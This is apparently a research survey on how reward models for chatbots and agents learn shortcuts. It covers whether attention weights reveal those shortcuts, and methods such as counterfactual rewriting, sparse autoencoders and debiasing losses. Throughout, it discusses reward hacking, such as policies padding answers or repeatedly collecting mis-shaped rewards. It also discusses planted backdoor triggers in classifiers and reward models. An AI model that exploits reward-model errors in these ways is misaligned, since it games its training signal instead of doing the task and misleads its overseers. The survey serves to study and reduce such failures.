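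Developers can test a reward model for a shortcut by changing the suspected cue, keeping the quality of the answer fixed, and seeing whether the score changes. To test a policy, they can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The two problems can also need different remedies. When Luo and colleagues' robot opened the wrong drawer, correcting the reward largely solved the problem. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reward for the answer was already correct, and they had to add rewards for causal importance and sufficiency, or first train on examples of good reasoning. Developers could instead score the reasoning with a learned reward model, but the policy could then learn to write whatever reasoning that model scores too highly.

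## Does attention show what a reward model relies on?

Many reward models are transformers, which compute attention weights whenever they process an input. Researchers have used such weights to estimate how much each step of an episode should count, and agents trained with these estimates often learn faster. This is good evidence that attention is useful for training, but not that it shows which cue a reward model has learned. There is very little direct evidence on that question. In other transformers, attention weights have sometimes been high on the input that led to an answer and sometimes low.

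### A weighted sum of step rewards

The usual reward model gives every step equal weight in the total. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, argued that people don't judge this way, because a few remarkable moments can decide which behaviour they prefer. Their model scores a segment of H steps with a weighted sum:

score = Σₜ wₜ rₜ,  where wₜ = (1/H) Σᵢ aᵢₜ

Here aᵢₜ is the attention weight from step i to step t, so wₜ is the average attention that step t receives. The weights sum to 1. The reward rₜ depends only on the steps up to t, but the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment. Training compares the scores of two segments with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

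The researchers labelled the pairs of segments themselves, then trained agents on stored recordings. These are the average results, as normalised scores for the first two groups of tasks and success rates for the third:

| Tasks | Equal weights, no memory | Equal weights, LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
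| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain in the mazes is large, but the comparison changes the type of network as well as the weighting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

To show that the weights mark critical events, Kim and colleagues plotted them for one successful and one failed segment in a maze. The weights spiked when the simulated robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. These are plausible critical events, but two plots can't show how often the weights spike when nothing important happens, or how often they don't spike when something important does. *PrefMMT* (2024), which describes a later model with separate attention for states and actions, also uses plotted examples to support its claim that the attention is meaningful.

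Kim and colleagues train the agents on the step rewards rₜ without the attention weights, so reward errors at low-weight steps could cause problems. Suppose a step has a weight of 0.001 and the model overrates its reward by 10. The segment's score changes by only 0.01, so the preference labels hardly correct the error, but an agent that reaches this step receives the full extra 10. The network computes all the step rewards with the same parameters, which may limit such errors. Still, a step with a low attention weight can strongly affect the agent's training.

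### Spreading one score over an answer

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used attention to speed up the training of language models. A chatbot normally receives its whole reward at the end of an answer. Their method takes the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, averages them over its attention heads (parallel sets of weights) and uses them to divide the reward among the answer's tokens. If the reward model gives the whole answer a score of r, token t receives

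βαₜr, plus (1 − β)r if it is the last token

where αₜ is the attention on token t and β sets how much of the score to spread out. If r is 2, β is 1 and an answer's four tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, their rewards are 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

The researchers also tried dividing the score equally among the tokens, which tests whether attention adds anything to the benefit of more frequent rewards. These are the average rewards during training:

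| Task | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Attention clearly helped with film reviews, where training matched the best reward from ordinary training in fewer than half as many steps. In dialogue, equal shares provided about 86% of the improvement. The difference for summaries was within the margin of error.

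Chan and colleagues also claim that a policy that is optimal for the new rewards is optimal for the original ones. This is correct under their assumptions. They rescale the attention weights to sum to 1 over the answer's tokens, and they don't discount later rewards. The token rewards add up to βr + (1 − β)r = r, so every complete answer keeps its original total reward.

Their proof is less direct. It uses a theorem about rewards that equal the change in a "potential" from one state to the next. The theorem assumes that each state has a fixed potential, but their potential depends on how the current policy would finish the answer, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The simple sum gives the same conclusion without the theorem.

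The method also can't remove a shortcut, because it leaves each answer's total reward unchanged. If the reward model gives a long wrong answer 2 and a short correct answer 1, the totals remain 2 and 1 however the attention is distributed. If attention did reveal the shortcut, the method would send most of the reward to the padding, and the policy might learn to pad its answers even sooner. A policy can therefore learn faster even when the reward model relies on the wrong cue. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that better optimisation could make a policy exploit the reward model's errors more. They didn't observe this, but say they haven't fully explored it.

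Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole answer's score. If an answer with a score of −2 contains a correct fact and an insult, and both get high attention weights, the method penalises both. As with tiles on a slide, a token's weight doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the score.

### Attention from a model that never sees the labels

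In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) took attention from a different network. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, uses the attention of a world model trained to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. They assume that the steps most useful for this prediction are also the ones a person would notice when judging the behaviour.

The reward model learns from preferences in the usual way, with an extra penalty if its step rewards differ from the world model's attention. Let G be the reward model's own predicted total and αₜ the world model's attention on step t:

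loss = preference loss + λ × average of ( rₜ − αₜG )²

If G is 10 and the weights on three steps are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the penalty pulls the rewards towards 5, 3 and 2. The constant λ sets the strength of this pull.

Verma and Metcalf used preferences from a simulated judge and measured performance relative to an agent trained on the true reward. Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 on robot-arm tasks and 0.59 on walking and running, compared with 0.56 and 0.48 for PEBBLE, the method it builds on. When Verma and Metcalf replaced the attention weights with equal ones, performance was about the same as PEBBLE's or slightly better. The attention weights therefore improved performance more than simple smoothing did.

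However, this attention can't show what the reward model relies on. If someone reversed every preference in a fixed set of recordings, the reward model would learn the opposite behaviour, but the world model's attention would stay the same. When the researchers made λ so large that the preferences had almost no influence, the agent failed to learn the task.

Verma and Metcalf expect the attention only to mark critical events, not to match a person's reward function. They define critical events loosely, as states that are enough to summarise a trajectory. Their evidence is again qualitative. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the world model's attention was high on the point from which the character jumped towards a rope.

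### Later methods

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, train a transformer to predict an episode's return. To get the reward for one step, they set every attention weight in the final row to zero except that step's, then run the rest of the network. The result depends on the step's content as well as its attention weight, so it comes closer to measuring the step's contribution than the weight alone does.

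These step rewards don't have to add up to the return, so the method can introduce new errors. Holmes and Chi describe a game in which an agent must walk past a cliff to a goal. If a reward-shaping method mistakenly gives a positive reward to a state before the goal, the agent can collect it forever by returning to that state. They found that methods based on LSTMs had this problem.

Their own method worked well in 10 of 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm when it used recordings from agents that were still learning. With recordings of random behaviour, it did better than a single reward at the end of the episode in seven combinations, about the same in four and worse in two. They say that only these practical results justify the method.

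Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, applied the idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The ordinary method scores an answer by how much more likely each token has become since training began, and counts all tokens equally. The new version, AttentionPO, weights them:

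score = β × L × Σₜ aₜ log( πₜ / πₜ⁰ )

L is the number of tokens, πₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t, πₜ⁰ is the probability it gave before this training, and β here sets the strength of the training signal. Setting every weight aₜ to 1/L gives the ordinary method. To get the weights, the researchers ask the original model which of two answers is better and record the attention from its one-token verdict to each answer.

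AttentionPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval to 60.8% for an instruction-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 49.0% for the ordinary method. On Arena-Hard, another set of test prompts, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary method (52.1% against 54.0%). Unlike Chan and colleagues' method, AttentionPO changes how whole answers compare, so the argument about unchanged totals doesn't apply to it.

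One of the paper's experiments shows that a good training result is weak evidence about what the attention weights mean. Transformers often put a lot of attention on the first token, whatever it is. In this model, the first token of an answer received about 8% of the total attention, and Huang and colleagues normally reset its weight to the average. When they left the excess in place, three of the four benchmark scores fell, mostly by a little, and the fourth rose slightly. The weights were still useful for training despite this obvious distortion. Huang and colleagues say they don't assume attention is interpretable.

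A more complete explanation of a reward model's score can be less useful for training. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how strongly each token influences a process reward model's score and whether it raises or lowers it. Training worked better with only the size of the influence than with both size and direction, although the direction is essential for understanding the score.

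The steps that influence a model may also differ from those that led to success. *RREDCoT* (2026) found that standard attribution methods and methods that estimate credit by sampling captured different aspects of a language model's reasoning.

### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention shows what a model relies on. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing high-attention words often had little effect, while removing low-attention words sometimes changed the result drastically.

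Different attention weights can give the same prediction. If two steps both have a value of 3, their weighted average is 3 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The attention map makes the first step look decisive in one case and the second step in the other, although swapping the weights doesn't change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results don't fully refute an explanatory role for attention, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). This view is reasonable because a model that computed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did combine its inputs that way, even if other weights would have given the same answer. Its attention can therefore accurately describe part of the calculation.

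Much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation is for. To find a shortcut, a developer needs to know how the score would change if the cue changed, and attention weights don't show that. But they could still help the developer choose which cues to test. The early experiments mostly used text classifiers, so tests on newer transformers are more relevant to reward models.

### Tests on newer transformers

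Some results suggest that attention can show what a model relies on. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes text classifiers trained to respond to a planted trigger word. When the trigger was present, a small set of attention heads concentrated their weights on it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tested ten language models on questions about a false claim in their prompt. Attention to the claim was higher on average when a model answered incorrectly, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten models, even after adjusting for the claim's length. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that attention contains some information about misleading cues.

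Tests that change the model's inputs or internal calculations give more mixed results. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examined a small transformer that takes a list of numbers as input and was trained on a problem in number theory. The researchers measured each number's effect by changing the network's internal activity at that position. The 31st number had the largest effect but received less than 1% of the attention in the head examined. The 11th was one of the two that received the most attention, but its effect was not among the ten largest.

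The same attention mechanism can also be informative in only some settings. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) tested a system that detects fake speech. For one of two standard types of attack, attention correlated with the measured effect of the inputs (0.62). For the other, the correlation was −0.28, which was not statistically different from zero. The attention maps were numerically stable in both cases, so checking their stability would not have revealed which one was unreliable.

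Attention can fail to show a cue that affects a model's answers. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026), nine models judged disaster damage from images, and adding a place name and the date of a disaster to the question made them more likely to report damage that wasn't there. Attention from the question to the parts of the image was almost the same with and without this cue, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

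The researchers then blocked attention to the cue. Blocking it only at the position where the model produces its answer changed the false alarm rate by at most 1.9 percentage points. Blocking it at every position after the cue lowered the rate from 32.8% to 11.3%, slightly below the 13.6% without a cue. The cue had mainly influenced the answer through the words between the cue and the answer.

A reward model could use a cue in the same indirect way. Suppose the word "certainly" near the start of an answer changes the network's representation of a later full stop, and the final token then puts most of its attention on that full stop. An attention map of the last layer would highlight the full stop and miss "certainly". Chan and colleagues use only this layer, so their token rewards could miss such a cue.

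Averaging over heads can also hide strong attention to a cue. If four of 32 heads put 90% of their attention on the cue and the rest put 1% on it, the average is only about 12%.

High attention can also mislead. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied language models that answered multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option. The researchers measured how often certain attention heads focused most on that option's letter. The rate was 66–91% when the model followed the hint and 14–18% when it did not follow it. This gap alone doesn't show that the heads were responding to the hint, because the letter also appears in the list of options. When there was no hint, the rate was still 22–47% if the model chose the same wrong option, compared with 4% if it answered correctly, so part of the attention reflects the answer the model is about to give.

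### What researchers have tested in reward models

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) examined attention in a reward model trained on conversations, dividing each prompt and answer into ten equal parts. Attention built up fairly steadily from part to part when the model judged correctly, but jumped in the later parts when it was wrong. Zang concludes that too much attention to the end of the text causes mistakes, but the most difficult conversations could also produce both the jump and the mistake.

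Zang also hid increasing amounts of the text, starting from the beginning. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after 80% of the text was hidden. This is better evidence than attention of what the model relies on, because it tests the effect of changing the input. It suggests that the last part of the text is often enough to choose an answer, though that part may contain legitimate evidence of quality.

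Zang then trained a reward model to imitate the attention of a network that reads both answers together. In 100 comparisons of helpful answers, a chatbot trained with this reward model won 37, tied 39 and lost 24 against one trained with an ordinary reward model. Like the results for the other methods, this suggests that attention can help train a reward model, but it doesn't establish whether attention reveals the cue behind a score.

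Research on agents offers some indirect support. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) found that a simulated driving agent put 7.1% of its attention on the planned route when its reward had no navigation term, compared with 16.4% and 33.5% for two agents with navigation rewards. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a second ball to the game Pong. The trained agents' attention stayed partly on this ball, although hitting it earned nothing. These experiments show that attention can reflect an agent's reward and reveal a distraction, but an agent's attention is not the same as a reward model's.

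*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also tests reward models by inserting a trigger into the prompt and rescoring the same two answers. The trigger works if the preferred answer no longer scores higher than the other. The study uses sparse autoencoders, not attention, to look for such problems.

No published study appears to have planted a cue in trajectory data, confirmed that a reward model relied on it, and then tested whether the model's attention revealed it. Tien and colleagues used gradients to diagnose errors in their robot reward models, and they didn't plant the cues.

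### A planted-cue test for reward models

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests attribution methods on text classifiers. It inserts words that determine the label into part of the training data, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether an attribution method ranks those words highest. The same approach could work for a reward model that learns from pairs of 100-step episodes.

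In the main version, the experimenters would put a small coloured square on 20 steps of each preferred episode and on none of the other episode in the pair. They would choose the steps at random because attention often favours the beginning or end of a sequence, so marks that were always at the end could get high attention just because of their position.

After training, the experimenters would add or remove the square in new episodes and check that the scores change. They would then list the 20 steps with the most attention in each marked episode. A fifth of all steps are marked, so the list would include an average of 4 marked steps by chance. It would include 6 or more by chance in about one episode in six, so finding 6 in a single episode would be weak evidence that attention picks out the marked steps. Finding 14 would be clear evidence, because 14 or more would occur by chance in only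 about 2 of every 100 million episodes.

A conspicuous square might attract attention even if the reward model doesn't use it. The experimenters would therefore need a second reward model, trained on episodes in which the square appears equally often in preferred and rejected behaviour. The results would have to be read together with the effect of the square on the score:

| Does the square change the score? | Marked steps in the top 20 | Result |
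|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | Attention finds the shortcut |
| Yes | 4 | Attention misses the shortcut |
| No | 14 | False alarm |
| No | 4 | Correctly no warning |

A reward model with memory could also detect the square at step 10 and respond to it at step 50, so the experimenters should record attention on later steps too.

Another version would put the square on all 100 steps of each preferred episode, making it a constant cue like a laboratory's lighting. Counting marked steps would then be meaningless, so the experimenters would compare the same episode with and without the square. If adding the square raised the score from 1 to 3 but left the attention weights unchanged, the weights would not show that the model relied on the square.

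The square could also appear on 20 steps of every rejected episode and in no preferred episode, like the blue square that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added to healthy slides. Attention maps of the preferred episodes can't highlight a missing square, so the experimenters should count marked steps in the rejected episodes, then add the square to a preferred episode and see whether its score falls.

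## Which other methods find or reduce shortcuts in reward models?

The most direct way to find a shortcut is to change the suspected cue and see whether the score changes, as Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did when they deleted tumours from slides. A chatbot's answers are easy to edit, but an edit often changes more than the feature being tested. Developers can also train reward models in ways that discourage shortcuts. Several of these methods have improved accuracy on difficult tests, though some work only against cues that developers list in advance.

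### Rewriting an answer twice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model favours cheerful answers. If the gloomy answers in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing the average scores of the two groups would mix the effects of mood and typos. If the developer instead asked a language model to make each gloomy answer cheerful, the two versions would still differ in both ways, because language models often correct typos without being asked.

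*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting each answer a second time. The language model changes the feature, then changes it back, and the researchers compare the two rewritten versions. Neither version contains the typos, so the typos can't affect the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same principle when they edited answers for length and jargon.

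To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that shouldn't matter to a reward model: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review received these scores:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, as expected. Across the dataset, the error from a single rewrite grew as the typos became more common, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near 0.

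The proof that this works assumes that the language model makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the reward separately from the feature under test. The first assumption may fail for length. If the language model adds useful facts when it lengthens an answer and drops them when it shortens one, the two rewrites differ in content as well as length.

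When Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models of the time, length had a much smaller effect than in estimates from simple averages. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. This is a good reason for caution about studies that only correlate length with reward, but it doesn't explain the results of Singhal and colleagues, whose chatbots wrote much longer answers after training.

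Double rewriting can only test a feature that someone has named. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for unnamed ones by generating explanations of a reward model's choices and using edited answers to filter them. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six candidate shortcuts in one reward model. To correct these shortcuts, a language model adds the suspected cue to only the worse answer in a pair, and the reward model is then trained on the edited pairs. A sample of 50 pairs can reveal common cues, but it has about a 60% chance of missing a cue that occurs in 1% of pairs.

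### Removing steps and replaying the episode

For an agent's actions, researchers can sometimes test directly whether a step mattered to the outcome. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, do this with agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a successful episode and remove one step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it.
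2. Replay the remaining steps in the simulation.
3. If the task still succeeds, mark the removed steps as redundant and leave them out of all later tests.
4. If the task fails, mark the step as necessary.

Removing a necessary step makes the task fail, but removing an unnecessary step can too. In one example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. Without the return, the agent would still be in the bathroom and the task would fail, but the return is needed only because of the unnecessary trip to the bathroom. Testing the steps in order helps because the algorithm removes the bathroom trip before it tests the return.

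Wen and colleagues used the results to train agents, but the same test could help check a reward model. Suppose a coding agent runs an unnecessary search, and replay confirms that the program still passes its tests without the search. If deleting the search from the record makes the reward model's score drop sharply, the model is probably rewarding the search itself.

Replay can't show whether steps that only gather information are necessary. Suppose an agent reads a door code from a note and then types it. If researchers remove the reading step, the replayed agent still types the recorded code and the door opens, so the reading step would wrongly appear redundant. Wen and colleagues therefore label all such steps necessary by default. Replay has the same problem with written reasoning, because deleting a line leaves the recorded answer unchanged. Researchers would have to let the model produce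 a new answer, as Yu and colleagues did when they cut the reasoning short.

Replay also requires an environment that developers can reset to the same starting point. They can't reset most conversations with real people, and it is difficult to restore a robot's surroundings exactly after it spills a drink.

### Reading a reward model's internal features

Another approach is to look for the cue inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build a reward model around a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Qin and colleagues used to find visual patterns in tissue. It breaks the reward model's internal activity into features, and the reward is their weighted sum:

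reward = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the answer and wᵢ is its weight. A language model describes each feature after reading the texts that activate it. If one feature detected flattery and had a large positive weight, a developer could set the weight to 0, which would leave the scores of answers without flattery unchanged.

This makes the score easier to break down than attention weights do, but someone still has to decide which features are shortcuts. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations, programming and other technical or structured text. It could help the model recognise careful reasoning, or reward any answer that looks technical. Editing answers would help distinguish these possibilities. *SAFER* (2025) similarly uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in an existing reward model.

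Fein and colleagues use a simpler method for shortcuts that they can name. To find the direction that represents wordiness, they average the reward model's internal activity over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the activity for a new answer, the correction is

h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected activity is (0, 4). The final layer then calculates the reward without the part that represented wordiness.

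The correction reduced biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the hedging correction, every model preferred plain answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. The method was much less effective against sycophancy and sensitivity to particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases depend on context in ways that a single direction can't capture.

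*BiasReducer* (2026) makes a related correction to the final layer's weights. For each new dataset, it chooses which attributes to correct and by how much, but the attributes must come from a predefined list.

### Giving sensitive pairs less weight

Developers can also run edit tests during training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) measures how much a reward model's preference in each training pair depends on superficial features, and reduces the influence of the pairs where it depends on them most.

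Let m be the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of the preferred answer with plainer formatting, less padding, a more neutral tone or fewer stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores these versions, which gives a new margin m′ for each. The pair's sensitivity s and its weight w in the training loss are

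s = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the preference)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The constant μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.7 when the formatting is removed, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much. If the margin falls to −0.1, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

These are the accuracies on RM-Bench, where the more elaborate style belongs to the wrong answer in hard pairs and to the correct one in easy pairs, in percent:

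| Base model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 36.0 |

DynaCF raised the smaller model's accuracy on the hard pairs only to chance (50%). The model could often identify the better answer when style didn't differ, choosing correctly in 78.2% of the normal pairs, where both answers have the same style. On the hard pairs, its preference for elaborate answers still cancelled out this ability. DynaCF removed less than a fifth of the model's accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs.

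When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor predictor of which pairs will lead it to learn them.

DynaCF can only detect cues that its editing rules change, and it edits only the preferred answers. It also adds no new evidence to the data. If every preferred answer contained the same irrelevant phrase, reducing the weight of the pairs would weaken the training signal, but it would still favour the phrase.

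### Penalising a list of shortcuts

Ye and colleagues penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with features on a list. Their method, PRISM, measures length and vocabulary variety with simple rules, and uses GPT-4o to rate features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature within a training batch. If the reward has a correlation of 0.6 with length and 0.2 with sycophancy, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

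PRISM also changes the preference loss so that the model needs a larger margin when two answers have similar values for the listed features. In these pairs, the listed shortcuts can't explain the preference, so training depends more on other differences. The list includes helpfulness and creativity, which is odd because people often have good reasons to prefer helpful answers.

After training, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet it scored 90.6% on the easy pairs and only 46.9% on the hard ones, so style still strongly affected its choices. Its average of 71.0% was the highest in the comparison, but on the hard pairs it did about as well as the second-place model, which scored 46.6%.

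Fein and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this contrast. A correlation pooled over many questions can be zero even if length affects the choice between answers to the same question. For example, a model could score the longer answer to each question higher but give lower scores to answers about code, which tend to be long. The two effects could cancel in the pooled correlation. PRISM could also be responding to a feature that isn't on its list, such as Markdown formatting.

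### Training without naming the shortcut

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, a method that uses a language model to list the qualities a good answer to each question should have. The language model then rewrites answers so that one quality, such as accuracy, gets better or worse, and the reward model learns to rank the better version higher.

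Crome also takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Both answers are now useless, so any difference in score must come from something other than how well they answer the question. If d is the difference between their scores and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the loss for the pair is

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when they differ by 2. This training makes the model less likely to reward length or formatting alone, even though no one specifies which features to ignore.

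Crome raised RewardBench accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model that compares two answers directly, and from 79.1% to 85.5% for one that scores each answer separately. RRM, an earlier method that also mixes answers from different questions, reached 82.5% and 83.5% respectively. However, RRM did better than Crome on the difficult chat questions when the models scored answers separately (69.2% against 65.8%).

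Crome's gain was much larger on the 1,105 pairs in which the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one, with accuracy rising from 65.3% to 83.1%. This suggests the model relied less on length, but one of the paper's examples treats conciseness as a quality to improve. If many of the rewritten answers trained the model to prefer concise text, it could instead have learned a bias towards short answers, which would also raise accuracy on these pairs. Testing it on pairs in which the correct answer is longer would help to rule this out.

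Crome's results also depend on the language model's judgments of quality. When Gemma-3-27B-IT replaced Gemini-2.0-Flash, accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2%. The trained reward model outperformed both language models on this benchmark, so it did more than reproduce their judgments.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training also changes that part to make the prediction as difficult as possible. A third network reconstructs the original representation from both parts, which prevents the model from discarding information. The method doesn't need a list of shortcuts or good qualities.

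The researchers tested CausalRM with a planted cue. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added it independently to each answer, a model that chose the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. These are the accuracies on conversations like those used in training:

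| Reward model | Trained and tested without the phrase | Trained and tested with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

This is strong evidence that CausalRM resisted this cue, but it's not obvious why. The phrase predicted preferences in training, and the second network pushes anything that predicts preferences out of the unused part, so information about the phrase should tend to end up in the part that determines the reward. The main thing working against this is a penalty on the total amount of information in that part, which doesn't distinguish between the phrase and real signs of quality. The training data also contained some pairs in which only the rejected answer had the phrase. Without those pairs, CausalRM couldn't learn from the labels that the phrase was irrelevant, and it might do much worse.

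### When a correction creates another problem

Removing one shortcut can make another more influential. In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small chatbot with a reward that included a length penalty:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 4, the penalty takes 12 points from a 300-token answer. It shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When λ was 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

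A test of the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss this, because the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly under the corrected reward, and these may differ from anything in the test set. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated only on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another cue or goes too far, even if the researchers know the true reward for every test answer.

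The paper recommends using the corrected reward to train chatbots or select answers, then checking the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. It also recommends repeating this process with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published methods in its survey had enough reported evidence to establish that a correction had succeeded.

Yang and colleagues did check whether trained models' answers were correct. A model trained with CausalRM's rewards averaged 74.0% on two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model. The correction clearly helped overall on those problems, but correctness alone doesn't show whether the model also came to favour some other superficial feature.

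### Do step labels help?

Early comparisons of outcome and process training used mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that on school problems, outcome labels produced about as many correct final answers as step labels. But reducing reasoning errors required step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

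Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found a larger advantage for step labels on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model. The two models were trained on different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that used both kinds of label on the same solutions, and the step labels still gave better results. This is good evidence that step labels can help a reward model choose correct solutions, but the researchers didn't test whether the improvement came from avoiding shortcuts.

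More recent work on agents compares ways of assigning credit when the final reward is simply whether the task succeeded. GRPO gives every step in an episode the same credit. GiGPO adds separate credit for individual steps, which it estimates from final rewards. Wen and colleagues report these success rates:

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | TrajEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 78.1% | 86.7% | 92.2% |
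| 1.5B, WebShop | 58.3% | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 87.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% |
| 7B, WebShop | 65.9% | 68.8% | 82.0% |

Step credit helped the smaller model more. It wasn't essential, since RLOO, which also gives the whole episode the same credit, reached 76.0% with the larger model on WebShop. TrajEvolve's results reflect both finer credit and training on improved versions of the agents' old episodes. Removing those episodes hurt performance more than removing the step credit. The reward was correct in all of these experiments, so the gains came from faster or better learning, not from fixing a reward model's shortcut.

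Many step labels also come from outcomes, because developers often estimate them from the fraction of a step's continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. A wrong step can get a high label if the language model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step can get a low label if the rest of the problem is hard. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that these labels generally produced worse process reward models than labels from people or from a language model that judged each step.

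Process reward models can also give high scores to obvious errors. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution states that x is at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The process reward model gave this step a score of 0.973, and the solution reached the wrong answer.

To find the cause, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features whose activity differed between highly scored wrong steps and all other steps. They then scored each step several times, setting these features to different values, and averaged the scores, giving more weight to common values. Suppose a feature is absent from 75% of steps, and a step scores 0.5 without it and 0.9 with it. The adjusted score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6, whether or not the step originally had the feature.

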